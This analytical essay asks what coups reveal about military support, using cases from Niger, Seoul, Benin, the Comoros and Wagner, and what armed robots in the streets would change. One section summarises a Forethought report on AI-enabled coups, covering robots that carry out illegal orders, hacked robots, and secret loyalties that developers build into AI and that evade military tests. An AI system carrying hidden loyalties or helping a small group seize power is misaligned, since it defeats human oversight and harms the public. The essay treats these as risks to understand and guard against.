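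Turkey is a weak test of the three theories because all of them predict that the coup would fail. The plotters were outnumbered, which is why the battle theory predicts they would lose. Carnegie Endowment (2016) says that they acted outside the chain of command and so could not muster enough forces. The plotters were also unpopular. Esen and Gumuscu, in *Turkey*, stress the ruling party's control of the media and the legitimacy it drew from elections, which gave even opposition parties a reason to support the system. In an article from SETA, a pro-government research institute, the historian Koçak mentions the collapse of the plotters' chain of command but considers public resistance more important. Officers also had good reason to expect one another to stay out of the coup.

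An army major warned the authorities at 2:45 pm, but War on the Rocks notes that official accounts do not explain what happened in the roughly seven hours before the plotters began to move in Istanbul. Some people have concluded that the government staged the coup attempt. One of their arguments is that Turkey had shown few of the usual warning signs. Small Wars Journal (2025) responds by citing a forecast that ranked Turkey 11th in the world for the risk of a failed coup in 2016.

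### Niger, July 2023

The success of the coup in Niger suggests that broadcasts had not lost their power. On 26 July 2023, members of the presidential guard shut President Mohamed Bazoum inside his residence in Niamey. For most of that day they looked like a narrow faction. The president's office announced online that the army and the national guard were ready to attack them if they did not come to their senses. Some of Bazoum's supporters marched towards the palace, and guards drove them off with warning shots.

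Late that evening, Colonel-Major Amadou Abdramane declared on national television that the defence and security forces had ended Bazoum's rule. Nine other men in the uniforms of several services stood behind him. The next day, the army's chief of staff issued a statement endorsing the declaration. He said the command wanted to avoid a bloodbath between the forces and to protect the president and his family. The commander of the guard, General Abdourahamane Tchiani, did not present himself as the country's new leader until 28 July.

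The mixed uniforms were better evidence of military support than ten guardsmen would have been, because they suggested that separate services had joined. But there were still only ten men, and nobody watching could tell how many soldiers each one represented. The army command settled the matter by stating that the army would not fight. The command did not praise the plotters or say that most officers agreed with them, but a military consensus requires only that the army not fight.

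The command's stated reason closely matches what Singh heard from officers in Ghana. But the guards were also holding the president, and an assault might have killed him, which favours the battle theory. Some generals may also have sympathised with the coup and cited the risk of bloodshed as a respectable excuse. The coordination theory fits Niger well, but the other two remain possible.

Bazoum posted a message from captivity saying that Nigeriens would protect their democratic gains, and his foreign minister called on them to resist. Orbach was therefore right that plotters would struggle to keep their rivals quiet, but speaking out didn't save the government, and neither Bazoum nor his minister could show that even one battalion was coming to help.

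### Reluctant soldiers in Seoul

In a self-coup, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law late on 3 December 2024 and sent special forces to the National Assembly. The soldiers' presence was weak evidence of whether the army supported the self-coup, because they were following orders from their lawful commander-in-chief and many knew little about their mission.

The troops' behaviour was more informative. Live broadcasts and phone videos showed armed soldiers breaking windows to get into the building but mostly avoiding harm to the staff and protesters who blocked their way. One soldier bowed in apology as he left. Lawmakers, some of whom had climbed over the fence, voted 190 to 0 to end martial law about two and a half hours after Yoon declared it. The troops withdrew, and Yoon agreed before dawn to lift martial law.

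When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it attributed the quick vote to citizens' resistance and to soldiers and police carrying out their orders passively. The generals in Moscow had also been reluctant but had hidden it from one another. In Seoul, anyone with a phone, including other soldiers, could see the soldiers' reluctance. The vote then gave the soldiers a lawful reason to all stop at the same time.

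### Guinea-Bissau and Benin, late 2025

Two events in West Africa within a fortnight had opposite outcomes. On 26 November 2025, the day before Guinea-Bissau was due to publish its presidential election results, officers announced on state television that they had taken control. The next day, a senior general, Horta Inta-A, took the oath as transitional president. By Singh's standards this was a strong coup, because it was quick and orderly and a general led it in person.

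Some observers thought the coup in Guinea-Bissau was too orderly. The president, Umaro Sissoco Embaló, had told French media by telephone that soldiers had deposed him, and his critics accused him of arranging the takeover to avoid losing the election. Goodluck Jonathan, a former president of Nigeria who was there to observe the election, called it a "ceremonial coup". Nobody has proved the accusation. But if the president and the army had agreed to fake a coup, it would have looked much like one with the whole army's support, so observers cannot use the usual signs of strength to tell the two apart.

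On 7 December, soldiers led by Lieutenant Colonel Pascal Tigri announced on Benin's state television that they had removed President Patrice Talon. Within hours the interior minister said that loyal forces had defeated the attempt, and Talon spoke on television that evening. The plotters had not captured him or won the support of a senior commander. Nigeria also sent fighter jets and troops, at the government's request, to help drive the plotters from the television station and a military camp. Benin's officers may have expected the coup to fail partly because a stronger neighbour was helping to defeat it.

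### What separates the cases

The table leaves out South Korea because it was a self-coup.

| Coup | Senior commanders | Main public opposition | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain 1981 | Divided, most of them waiting | The king, in uniform | Failed |
| Soviet Union 1991 | Sent troops but balked at shooting | Yeltsin | Failed |
| Turkey 2016 | Mostly opposed | Erdoğan and the First Army commander | Failed |
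| Niger 2023 | Accepted it within a day | The captive president and his foreign minister | Succeeded |
| Guinea-Bissau 2025 | Led it | No commander | Succeeded |
| Benin 2025 | Mostly loyal | Talon and the interior minister | Failed |

Unity of command matches the outcomes most closely. Coups succeeded where the senior commanders led or accepted them, even in Niger, where a single guard unit began the coup. But unity can be misleading, as in the Soviet case, where the generals had agreed on an easy task and had not yet faced the hard one.

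A rival message did not stop the coup in Niger. Who delivers the message seems to matter. The king and the First Army commander could speak to soldiers as their superiors, and their statements were direct evidence about what other units would do. Yeltsin had no such authority over the Soviet army, but he was standing on one of its tanks and nobody was arresting him. Bazoum could only say that he objected, which officers in Niger would already have assumed.

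The effect of visible hesitation is harder to judge. It probably hurt the Soviet plotters, but in Niger most of a day passed between the guard's first move and the broadcast, and the coup still succeeded. Hesitation can also be a symptom of a coup's weakness. Yanayev's hands may have shaken because he already suspected that the army would not shoot, in which case the cameras revealed that weakness more than they caused it. People also look for signs of weakness mainly in coups that failed, and few would remember Yanayev's hands if the Soviet coup had succeeded.

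Six chosen cases can't show how often any of this matters. Two successes out of six would suggest that a third of coups succeed, when about half do. Patterns are also easy to find by chance in so few cases. A feature that has nothing to do with success, and is equally likely to be present or absent in each coup, would still have a 1 in 32 chance of separating these successes perfectly from these failures. Among 20 independent features of this kind, there is about a 47% chance that at least one would do so. Singh's worldwide list of attempts is long enough to avoid this problem, but it can't replace the cases because it doesn't record details such as whose hands shook or which general went on television first.

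## What robots and drones in the streets would reveal

Soldiers in the streets are evidence of military support because they could have stayed away. Suppose a colonel drives past the presidential palace and sees forty armed robots and a few drones instead of an infantry company. He can be fairly sure that somebody gave an order, but he can't tell how many people agreed to carry it out.

### One decision or a thousand

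A thousand soldiers reach a palace only if almost all of them obey, along with the sergeants, captains and colonels between them and the general, so their arrival is an index of support in Jervis's sense. A thousand machines may need only one person to give the order. If so, their arrival is not such an index, because a narrow faction that controls the machines can field as many as a group with the whole army behind it. The colonel can't tell from the size of the display which of the two he is facing.

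The premise comes from *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the research organisation Forethought on how a small group could use AI to seize power. Forethought argues that even dictators now rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers, which spreads power through society, but that robots able to replace soldiers could obey one person. In one of the report's scenarios, officials rush robot soldiers into service during a confrontation with a rival power. The robots are trained to obey both the law and the head of state, but their training does not make clear which comes first, so they carry out some illegal orders.

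Forethought worries that plotters would no longer need human supporters. If so, onlookers who saw machines in the streets couldn't conclude that the plotters had any. Forethought adds that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when those battalions could keep other forces from intervening. If the coordination theory is right, they do this mainly by influencing what other officers believe, and a battalion of machines might influence those beliefs differently.

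A thousand soldiers from a single brigade may represent only a handful of independent choices, so they differ less from robots deployed by one decision than their numbers suggest. But soldiers keep making choices after they deploy. The troops in Seoul who avoided hurting anyone, and the Soviet generals who balked at storming the White House, revealed more about their armies through those later choices than by deploying. A robot that needs no operator can stand at a gate for twelve hours without providing any such evidence of anyone's attitude.

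### The missing soldiers

The colonel should also wonder why no soldiers came. The plotters may be a narrow faction with none to send. Plotters with broad backing have soldiers and good reason to show them, since they know other officers are watching.

An example with invented figures shows how much this could matter. The colonel again starts with a 20% belief that the plotters have broad backing, or odds of 1 to 4. Suppose there is a 10% chance that plotters with broad backing would put only machines on the streets, and a 50% chance that a narrow faction would. An all-machine display is then one-fifth as likely from plotters with broad backing as from a narrow faction. By Bayes's rule, seeing one lowers the colonel's odds to 1 to 20, so his belief falls to about 5%.

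If the army uses machines for so many jobs that both chances are 50%, the display gives him no information and his estimate stays at 20%. The table shows two other cases, also with illustrative numbers.

| The army's machines | Chance of an all-machine display if backing is broad | Chance if the faction is narrow | Belief in broad backing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual | 10% | 50% | 5% |
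| Fairly common | 25% | 50% | 11% |
| Ordinary | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| Ordinary and closely guarded | 50% | 25% | 33% |

The last row describes an army that guards its machines so well that a narrow faction would struggle to get them. Seeing the machines in the streets would then suggest that the plotters have military support, as seeing a company of the presidential guard would.

No known coup has relied mainly on machines, so nobody can measure these chances. The 10% may be too low, because popular plotters might send robots just to protect their soldiers, whom the officers in Ghana were also reluctant to risk. The 50% may be too high, because a faction too small to bring out a battalion may also be too small to control a fleet of robots.

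An officer who needs a 75% chance of success before joining would stay out at either 20% or 5%, but the drop makes him harder to win over later. To join, he needs further evidence that is 12 times as likely under broad backing as under a narrow faction if he starts at 20%, and about 60 times as likely if he starts at 5%.

Everyone who passes the palace sees the same robots and the same absence of soldiers, so the plotters' weakness could become common knowledge. For that to happen, officers also have to agree on what the display means, and they have no experience interpreting robots outside a palace, as they do with tanks after decades of seeing them there. A drone commander who works with robots every day may see nothing odd, while an infantry colonel may take the display as proof that the infantry refused to come. Each must then guess how the other has interpreted it.

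### The people behind the machines

Most military machines still depend on people, and those people's cooperation is informative. LSE IDEAS (2026), a foreign policy think tank at the London School of Economics, cites an estimate that the pilot's skill, experience and adaptability determine up to 80% of a drone mission's success. That estimate concerns combat in Ukraine, and a robot parked across a road needs much less from its operator, but somebody still has to charge it, repair it and keep its communications working. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) point out in *Delegating Destruction* that even an automated nuclear launch system would need people to design it and switch it on, and perhaps also to choose not to override it.

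This cooperation is stronger evidence when more people could have stopped the display. Suppose, again for illustration, that each person decides independently, with a 1% chance of refusing or raising the alarm if the plotters have broad backing and a 5% chance if the plotters are a narrow faction. The last column shows what the colonel should believe if he starts at 20% and learns only that nobody refused.

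| People who could refuse | Chance that nobody does if backing is broad | Chance if the faction is narrow | Belief in broad backing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 95% | 21% |
| 5 | 95% | 77% | 24% |
| 20 | 82% | 36% | 36% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.6% | 94% |

The figure for a hundred people is too high for an infantry company because its members copy one another. Even so, a display that depends on a hundred people is far better evidence of military support than one that depends on five.

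An all-machine display divided the odds of broad backing by five, and it takes about forty independent people to multiply them by five again. Forty robots with an operator each would therefore leave the colonel's chance of having broad backing roughly where it started, at about 20%, while forty robots under one operator would leave it at 5%.

The colonel can't see the operators. A soldier's presence at the gate is evidence that he agreed to come, but a robot's operator may be in a control room 50 kilometres away. The colonel has to guess whether one person or forty people put the robots there, and what those people knew. An operator can see the palace through the robot's camera, but the technicians who serviced the robots the day before may not have known where they were going.

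In one respect, machines may be better evidence of military support than soldiers. Garrisons that let a column of troops pass may only be unwilling to fire on fellow soldiers, which is a less likely explanation when the column is made up of robots. MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* describes a similar contrast between states. NATO countries typically try to shoot down Russian drones that enter their territory, but when three Russian fighter jets flew into Estonian airspace in September 2025, NATO aircraft intercepted them without firing. Commanders who let robots pass may still have lacked suitable weapons or thought that the robots belonged to the government.

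### Whose machines are they?

The army's markings on a robot suggest that it came from the army's stock. If several officers must approve its release, the markings also suggest that they did. The markings would therefore provide some of the evidence of military support that is lost when robots replace soldiers.

A robot's markings identify its owner, who may not control it. Forethought describes two ways the owner could lose control. A group with superior AI could hack robots the military had already deployed, or developers could build in a secret loyalty that the military's tests failed to detect. Either way, the robots would carry genuine markings even though no officer had agreed to support the coup.

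Secret loyalties would also undermine the evidence that comes from seeing a variety of units. Robots from five separately commanded brigades should be about as persuasive as five independent units of soldiers. But Forethought warns that a few compromised systems could give rise to a whole AI workforce with the same hidden loyalty, so the robots from all five brigades might answer to one person. As with soldiers, even a slight suspicion of this would make the display noticeably less persuasive.

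If a general's robots surround the palace, he can also blame hackers, and other officers may be unable to check. He can hardly deny sending soldiers. Sending robots therefore commits him less than sending soldiers, and it reveals less about how confident he is. Similarly, Lin-Greenberg (2022) notes in *Wargame of Drones* that governments can disavow a lost drone in a way that they can't when a crew is dead or in prison.

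Onlookers may not know which side the robots are on. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the government got its own robots to the palace first, whatever the plotters' backing, and that the two sides' robots look alike. With the earlier chances of 10% and 50% that the plotters' own display would be only robots, the colonel would find only robots at the palace 55% of the time if backing were broad and 75% if the faction were narrow. His belief that backing is broad would fall from 20% to about 15%, instead of to 5%. Not knowing who controls the robots would thus make him less suspicious of a narrow faction, but it would give no one a reason to think that the army supports it.

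What a display of machines reveals also depends on how the army divides control of them. Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent providers and that no single person control enough of it to stage a coup. If an army strictly followed the second rule, a narrow faction could field only its own share of the machines, and a large display would again require several people's consent. Onlookers who knew this could take a large display as evidence that those people had consented.

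### Officers beside the machines

A few senior officers could signal some of the military support that robots in the streets would not. Niger's army command publicly accepted a coup while soldiers were holding the president, and a command could do the same if robots were holding him.

Suppose, using the same illustrative figures as for units of soldiers, that each general is three times as likely to appear beside the machines if the plotters have broad backing, and that the generals decide independently. A colonel whose belief in that backing has fallen to 5% would go up to 13% after seeing one general, 31% after two, 57% after three and 80% after four. Had he started from 20%, three would have taken him past 75%, so without soldiers the plotters need one more general to get him past that level.

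The loss may be larger than that. A general who commands 10,000 people and appears with none of them gives people reason to wonder whether they would have come. If the colonel suspects that they refused, the general's presence counts for less than a factor of three.

How much a general's appearance reveals also depends on his job. The head of the drone force would reveal the least, because the robots' presence already suggests that he, or someone who can bypass him, is involved. An infantry general or an admiral would be better evidence of military support, since the robots could have been deployed without either of them. For the same reason, four generals from the drone force should not count as four separate signs of support.

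Seeing ordinary soldiers among the robots would also help the colonel a little. On the earlier figures, at least some soldiers would appear in 90% of displays by plotters with broad backing and 50% of displays by narrow factions. Seeing a few soldiers should therefore raise his belief that the plotters have broad backing from 20% to only 31%. Almost any faction can find a dozen soldiers, as Guaidó did, so the colonel would learn more from how many separate units they came from.

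### Uncrewed units in armies by late 2026

MIT News reports that about 100 countries have access to military drones. Some armies have also created separate forces for uncrewed weapons.

Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, which have their own brigades, reported striking more than 20,000 Russian servicemen in November, according to Militarnyi's *20,000 in November and More Than 50,000 in Autumn 2026* (2026). Ukrainian ground robots completed over 30,000 missions in October, up from 7,511 in January, as Farrell reports in *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). That count includes supply runs and evacuations, but some of the robots fight. Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman* relays Russian accounts of an assault by 28 armed robots, some with grenade launchers or anti-tank weapons. Livingstone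 (2026), in *‘We don’t have infantry’*, describes a Ukrainian front line that machines increasingly hold.

Russia also has separate Unmanned Systems Forces and is expanding their structure, according to Militarnyi's *Russia Establishes Unmanned Systems Forces* (2026). It has many ground robots, though nobody outside Russia seems to know how many. Vivdych's *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* (2026) notes that the Ukrainian General Staff's separate tally is only 3,213 since 2022.

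The United States plans to put its scattered drone efforts under a single headquarters, Autonomous Warfare Command. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the plan on 30 September 2026. The command would be the US military's twelfth combatant command, as Peniston reports in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (2026). Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a memo of 30 November that sets out the timetable:

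- By 4 December 2026, the Pentagon was to direct the services on career fields for robotics.
- By 31 December, it is to confer with Congress about the command's powers.
- By 7 January 2027, it is to send the president its choice of commander, a four-star officer.
- By 1 October 2027, the command is to reach its initial operational capability.

A new combatant command needs authorization from Congress. The memo adds that if Congress does not pass legislation, the defense secretary can delegate existing powers.

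As robots become a normal part of an army, the colonel has less reason to be suspicious when they appear without soldiers, which moves him from the first row of the earlier table towards the third. But if one headquarters directs most of the robots, he has more reason to think that a single decision sent them all. With both changes, a display of robots would do less damage to the plotters but would be no more persuasive.

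Organisational details could change this. In *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026), Hegseth says that each US service will also set up its own component command. If a service could withhold its machines, seeing Army and Navy robots together would imply that at least two services had consented. The new career fields might also matter, because they would create a group of robotics specialists who know one another, and other officers would hear if they refused.

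Heavy use in war also doesn't make robots ordinary everywhere. Forty armed robots outside a presidential palace in peacetime would be very strange even in Kyiv, although a robot carrying ammunition near Lyman is unremarkable. The chances in the table depend on what an army normally uses for guard duty and internal security, and the figures from the front provide little evidence of that.

### Drones as signals between states

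Most research on how people interpret military machines is about whether drones and automated weapons can show a state's resolve, meaning its willingness to fight instead of backing down, rather than whether they can signal military support in a coup.

A state that would never fight can still gain by threatening to, so its opponents have reason to doubt its threats. The traditional answer is that a threat is believable when making it requires spending or risking more than a bluffer would accept. Threats made with drones therefore seem less believable, because drones are cheap to send and put no crew at risk.

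Sterbenz and Trager (2019), in *Autonomous Weapons and Coercive Threats*, argue that cheap machines can still show resolve, but only against weak opponents. A state is willing to fight if

pv − c > 0,

where p is its chance of winning, v is the value of what it would win and c is the cost of the war. Suppose p is 0.8 and v is 10. If war costs 12, the state is bluffing, because 8 − 12 is less than 0. If autonomous weapons cut the cost to 3, it is willing to fight. An opponent who knows how cheap the war would be needs little further proof. Against an equal, though, c stays high because the enemy can strike back at the state's own cities. Sterbenz and Trager expect that risking soldiers' lives will remain a strong signal there, and will grow stronger as fewer wars require it.

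Between 2015 and 2017, Amy Zegart, a political scientist at Stanford, surveyed 259 foreign military officers studying at two American war colleges. According to Stanford FSI's *Armed drones changing conflict faster than anticipated, Stanford scholar finds*, she concluded that a state with armed drones can make credible threats against one without them. In a long war, resolve depends more on continuing to fight than on starting, and drones make it easier to continue. The officers were giving their opinions of advanced drones still in development, so the survey doesn't show how they would behave when facing them.

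Lin-Greenberg tested whether people with military experience respond differently to losing a drone than to losing a crewed aircraft. He divided 28 participants into seven teams, each acting as a US planning cell. Each team had thirty minutes to respond after a fictional country shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams lost an unarmed drone, and three lost an aircraft with four people aboard. All three crewed-aircraft teams recommended military strikes, but none of the drone teams did. The drone teams preferred measures such as diplomatic protests, fighter escorts for later flights and a show of force.

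Seven teams is a small sample, but the split would be surprising if the type of aircraft made no difference. If three of the seven teams were going to recommend strikes anyway, the chance that they would be exactly the three that lost a crew is 1 in 35. In a real parallel from 2015, Russia took no visible action after Turkey shot down one of its drones, but when Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet a month later, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria.

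Schwartz and Horowitz studied threats that a machine would carry out by itself. Their participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which Vladimir Putin threatens to use nuclear weapons if NATO attacks his forces there. In one version Putin would decide whether to launch, and in the other a computer would launch automatically.

| Participants | Did automation make the threat more believable? | Did it make people more willing to back down? |
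|---|---|---|
| 800 UK citizens, 2023 | Yes, by about 12 percentage points | Yes |
| About 1,060 UK citizens, 2024 | Yes | No clear effect |
| 117 UK members of parliament, 2024 | No clear effect | Yes, by about 9 percentage points |

The second study used milder wording, without the statement that a computer would make the final decision. The members of parliament put the chance of nuclear use at about 39% in both versions, but were less willing to cross Putin's line when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the members may have felt less sure of their estimates, or found backing down easier to justify to the public. The results are mixed, but each study gives some support to the idea that automating a threat helps the side making it.

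Showing resolve would not be enough for robots to persuade undecided officers in a coup. The formula above describes one decision-maker's resolve using only that side's chances, gains and costs, so a general whom nobody supports could easily satisfy it. A military consensus depends on what many officers expect of one another, and the plotters cannot create it by being determined, however determined they are.

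Automation strengthens a signal of resolve but undermines a signal of support. In Schwartz and Horowitz's theory, an automated threat is believable because the computer will carry it out even if every human involved would rather not. Since the threat doesn't need other people's agreement, it can't show that they agree. Sterbenz and Trager's finding about weak opponents doesn't carry over to coups, because a weak state facing a powerful one's drones already knows whose they are and how much force is behind them, while an undecided officer is still trying to find that out.

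The plotters' resolve would still matter to some officers. The Soviet plotters of 1991 failed partly because commanders doubted that anyone would carry out an order to shoot. Armed robots might remove that doubt. An officer who doesn't know what the rest of the army thinks may still stay in barracks because he believes the robots will fire. His fear would help the plotters, but it would depend on the force they control, and he might act differently once he thought the robots could be beaten.

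## Past seizures by mercenaries and other outside forces

No robotic coup has happened. The nearest human equivalent is an attempt to take power with mercenaries or other armed outsiders whom nobody could mistake for the national army. Fifty mercenaries can reach a palace without any officer's consent, as can fifty robots controlled by one person. Either group shows onlookers that the plotters have force, but not that the army supports them.

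Each mercenary has to agree to come, but that agreement is mainly evidence of good pay and reveals very little about the army. Cooper and Fontanellaz recount in *In 1977, 80 Mercenaries Nearly Took Over Benin* that, before the attack, advertisements in French newspapers for adventurous young men drew some 5,000 applicants. In the UN Security Council's *Report of the Security Council Special Mission*, from March 1977, a local official whom the attackers had captured testified that he heard one of them say they would make a million on the job.

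### Denard in the Comoros

The French mercenary Bob Denard helped overthrow several governments of the Comoros, a small island state off East Africa. In 1975 he worked for opponents of President Ahmed Abdallah. According to The National Interest's *Meet Bob Denard*, he gave local youths unloaded weapons and sent them racing across the main island in a show of force. Denard's mercenaries then besieged Abdallah in his villa on a neighbouring island until he surrendered, so the youths may have made no difference to the outcome.

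By 1978 Abdallah and Denard were allies. The new president, Ali Soilih, had banned religious practices and traditional ceremonies in a mostly Muslim country, and living standards had fallen. Abdallah and a former vice-president, both in exile, paid for a coup. That May, Denard landed on a beach north of the capital with about fifty men, many of them former French paratroopers. *Mercenary Coup in Comoros 1978* records that the regular armed forces offered no resistance and that most Comorans supported the coup. Soilih died in captivity about two weeks later. Abdallah became president again, and Denard stayed until 1989, commanding a presidential guard of about 500.

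If Soilih was as unpopular as this account suggests, a Comoran soldier in 1978 could expect his colleagues not to risk their lives for the president, whoever was attacking. The army's inaction therefore didn't depend on anyone thinking that Denard had military backing, and the attackers didn't need to supply evidence of a military consensus.

Denard returned on 28 September 1995 with 33 mercenaries and seized President Said Mohamed Djohar before the poorly equipped army knew what was happening. Abdallah's relatives brought vans to meet the attackers. Combo Ayouba, a Comorian colonel whom Denard had trained in the 1980s, became head of a transitional military committee. A few days later, two civilian politicians took over as acting presidents.

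Some of the Comorian army had joined Denard's coup by the time he surrendered. Deseret News' *Mercenary Who Took Over Comoros Islands Gives Up* (1995) reports that 300 rebel Comorian soldiers were sharing his barracks. Other accounts describe them as supporters he had gathered within five days. Either way, an officer looking at the coup after its first day saw a local colonel and local troops as well as foreigners.

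France, the former colonial power, ended the takeover after about a week. It landed about 600 commandos, some of whom fought 30 Comorian soldiers and four mercenaries, according to Deseret News' *Mercenary Surrenders on Comoros* (1995). Denard lost power but still removed President Djohar, whom the French freed but flew to the island of Réunion. Djohar could not return home until 1996.

### Benin, January 1977

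The attack on Benin best shows how people react to armed outsiders, because a UN mission interviewed witnesses a month later. At about seven in the morning on 16 January 1977, a cargo plane landed without permission in Cotonou, the seat of government. It carried 80 to 100 men under Denard, who called himself Colonel Maurin. They had come to overthrow President Mathieu Kérékou, who had taken power in a coup in 1972.

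The plotters knew that looking foreign was a problem. A plan they left behind at the airport called for 60 Europeans, plus 30 Africans for the purpose of "Africanizing" the operation. They had also prepared a proclamation naming Gratien Pognon, the founder of an opposition movement, as president. One witness thought the attackers near the palace were wearing Beninese uniforms.

The disguise failed because residents noticed that most of the soldiers were white, spoke French like Europeans and had badly sunburnt faces and arms. The attackers captured a Beninese sergeant, Jean Baptiste Favy, who recognised one of the Africans among them as Marc Soglo, a former soldier who had taken part in a failed coup in 1973 and escaped from prison. Soglo told Favy that he had come to save the country. He was a genuine local supporter, but because he was a fugitive, his presence was poor evidence of what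 serving officers thought.

The plan depended on undecided soldiers. Cooper and Fontanellaz write that the plotters expected the parachute battalion, which had a history of plotting against Kérékou, to join them if the first phase went well. Kérékou distrusted the battalion, and with North Korean help he had expanded his presidential guard and armed it better than any other unit. He was not in the palace during the attack. The attackers got close to it, but a single machine gun pinned down one of their two assault teams.

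Meanwhile, state radio repeatedly called on the army and the public to go to the airport and fight the mercenaries. Sylvain Lahami, a physical education instructor, heard the appeal and rode there on his motor scooter. One of the attackers shot and wounded him on his second trip there that morning. The officer in charge of palace security told the UN Security Council mission that the attackers began to retreat as reinforcements arrived from the main army camp. The attackers' plane took off at about ten o'clock. Six people on Benin's side died and 51 were wounded.

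According to Cooper and Fontanellaz, the long firefight emboldened other units to join in. The coordination theory would predict this, since the continued shooting at the palace showed undecided units that the government had not fallen. The government's broadcasts showed that it still held the radio station, and everyone heard at the same time that the attackers were foreigners. But the attackers had also met a stronger guard than they expected, which would explain their defeat under the theory of a coup as a battle. The guard held them up before the reinforcements arrived, so their exposure as outsiders probably influenced the later units more than it helped stop the first assault.

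### The Seychelles and Equatorial Guinea

The two other well-known attempts failed before onlookers had much to interpret. On 25 November 1981, with South African support, 53 mercenaries under Mike Hoare tried to overthrow President France-Albert René of the Seychelles and restore his predecessor, James Mancham. A customs official at the airport found weapons in one man's luggage and raised the alarm. After a long firefight with government troops, most of the attackers hijacked an aircraft and fled to South Africa.

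In March 2004, Zimbabwean authorities arrested Simon Mann and about 70 other men who had stopped in the country on their way to Equatorial Guinea. Prosecutors alleged that the plotters meant to replace President Teodoro Obiang with Severo Moto, an opposition politician living in exile in Spain, in return for oil rights.

| Attempt | Outside force | Army's response | Local figure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
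| Benin 1977 | 80 to 100 | Fought | Pognon, an opposition leader | Attackers withdrew after about three hours |
| Comoros 1978 | About 50 | Did not resist | Abdallah, a former president | Succeeded |
| Seychelles 1981 | 53 | Fought at the airport | Mancham, a former president | Most attackers fled |
| Comoros 1995 | 34 | Taken by surprise; some soldiers joined | Ayouba, a serving colonel | Took power, but France reversed it |
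| Equatorial Guinea 2004 | About 70 | Had no attack to fight | Moto, an exiled politician | Arrests before arrival |

### Did exposure as outsiders cause the failures?

All these countries had armies of at most a few thousand soldiers, and in every case a local figure was ready to govern. Both features may have been necessary for success, but they can't explain why some attempts succeeded and others failed. Foreign backing doesn't explain it either. Morocco and Gabon helped the attackers in Benin, and South Africa helped those in the Seychelles, but both attempts failed.

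Two other attempts support the same reading. In 1977, while President Mancham was in London, 60 to 200 supporters of René's party who had trained in Tanzania brought René to power in the Seychelles. They were not soldiers either, but they faced only the police. In 1988, 100 to 200 Tamil mercenaries attacked the Maldives on behalf of a local businessman, Abdullah Luthufi. The country's small security force fought back, and the attempt collapsed after India sent 500 paratroopers. Having a weak opponent and a local claimant was therefore not enough to ensure success, and in both the Maldives and the Comoros a foreign power was able to defeat the attackers.

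A visibly foreign force can succeed, as one did in the Comoros in 1978. The arrests and the customs search show little about whether looking foreign is a disadvantage, because local plotters with guns in their luggage would have run into the same trouble at the airport. Benin is the only failure in the table where exposure plausibly changed what undecided soldiers did, and even there the president was absent and the guard was unexpectedly strong.

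In 1995, being an outsider did not stop Denard from taking the capital or recruiting Comorian soldiers. It may have made it easier for France to justify removing him, since he was a French citizen holding an elected president captive. But France might have acted against a purely Comorian coup too.

Five attempts are too few to give a reliable success rate. Only one of those in the table brought lasting power, but even if outside forces succeeded half the time, as plotters in general do, five attempts would produce no more than one success about 19% of the time. The attackers took the capital twice, both times in the same country and with the same mercenary, Denard, so his local connections explain both captures as well as anything about the army does. By 1995 he had spent more than a decade there.

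Adding many more cases systematically would be hard, because hired foreigners working for exiles do not clearly meet Powell and Thyne's definition of a coup, which requires plotters from within the state. Attempts that plotters quietly abandon also usually go unreported, unlike those that police stop at an airport.

### Wagner's march on Moscow

In June 2023 the Wagner Group, a Russian private military company led by Yevgeny Prigozhin, turned back from the war in Ukraine with somewhere between 8,000 and 25,000 fighters. By the morning of 24 June they had taken a military headquarters in Rostov-on-Don, a city of a million people, and a column was driving towards Moscow. It got within 200 kilometres of the capital. Crisis Group's *Assessing the Wagner Group’s Aborted Run on Moscow* (2023) reports that the fighters shot down six helicopters and a plane, killing at least thirteen people, but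 met virtually no resistance on the ground.

If the coordination theory is right, this inaction could have started a rush to Prigozhin's side. Each garrison that let the column pass gave the next one a little more reason to think the army would not stop it. But no prominent commander or politician publicly joined him. Komin (2023), in *Who Was Prigozhin Counting On to Back His Failed Mutiny?*, concludes that Prigozhin was right to expect most of the army to stand aside but wrong to expect support from the elite.

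Several explanations fit the soldiers' behaviour:

- Some may have sympathised with Prigozhin, who said that he was marching against the defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, on the army's behalf.
- Crisis Group suggests that some may have doubted, even after President Vladimir Putin denounced the march on television, that Prigozhin had stopped acting on Kremlin orders.
- The coup researcher Brian Klaas, in The Garden of Forking Paths' *Why the Russian Coup Plot Failed*, argues that people were waiting to see who would win.

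An officer watching the column could not tell whether a garrison had let it through because it supported Wagner or because it was confused. Klaas argues that a few well-known allies could have started a chain of defections by announcing their support at the right moment. Instead, the most prominent announcement came from Putin, who called the march a betrayal on the morning of 24 June. Komin thinks Putin's clear support for the military leadership left other officials with no acceptable way to side with Wagner.

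The march ended that evening in a deal that the Kremlin said was brokered by the president of Belarus. Under its terms, the fighters would receive amnesty and Prigozhin would go into exile in Belarus. Security forces had reportedly set up defences in Moscow, but the column never reached them, so nobody knows whether they would have fought. Prigozhin died in a plane crash two months later.

Many observers doubt that Prigozhin's march was a coup attempt. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, called it a mutiny through which he hoped to renegotiate his contract with the state. Partlett (2023), in *Why Prigozhin's march on Moscow was not a coup*, traces it to a feud within the elite. An article in Russia Matters, based on more than 100 interviews with African mutineers, notes that mutineers act openly because they want people to know their demands, while coup plotters usually rely on secrecy. If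 Russian officers saw the march as a mutiny, they had less reason to stop it than if they had thought Prigozhin wanted to replace Putin. Their inaction is therefore weak evidence that they would have accepted a seizure of power.

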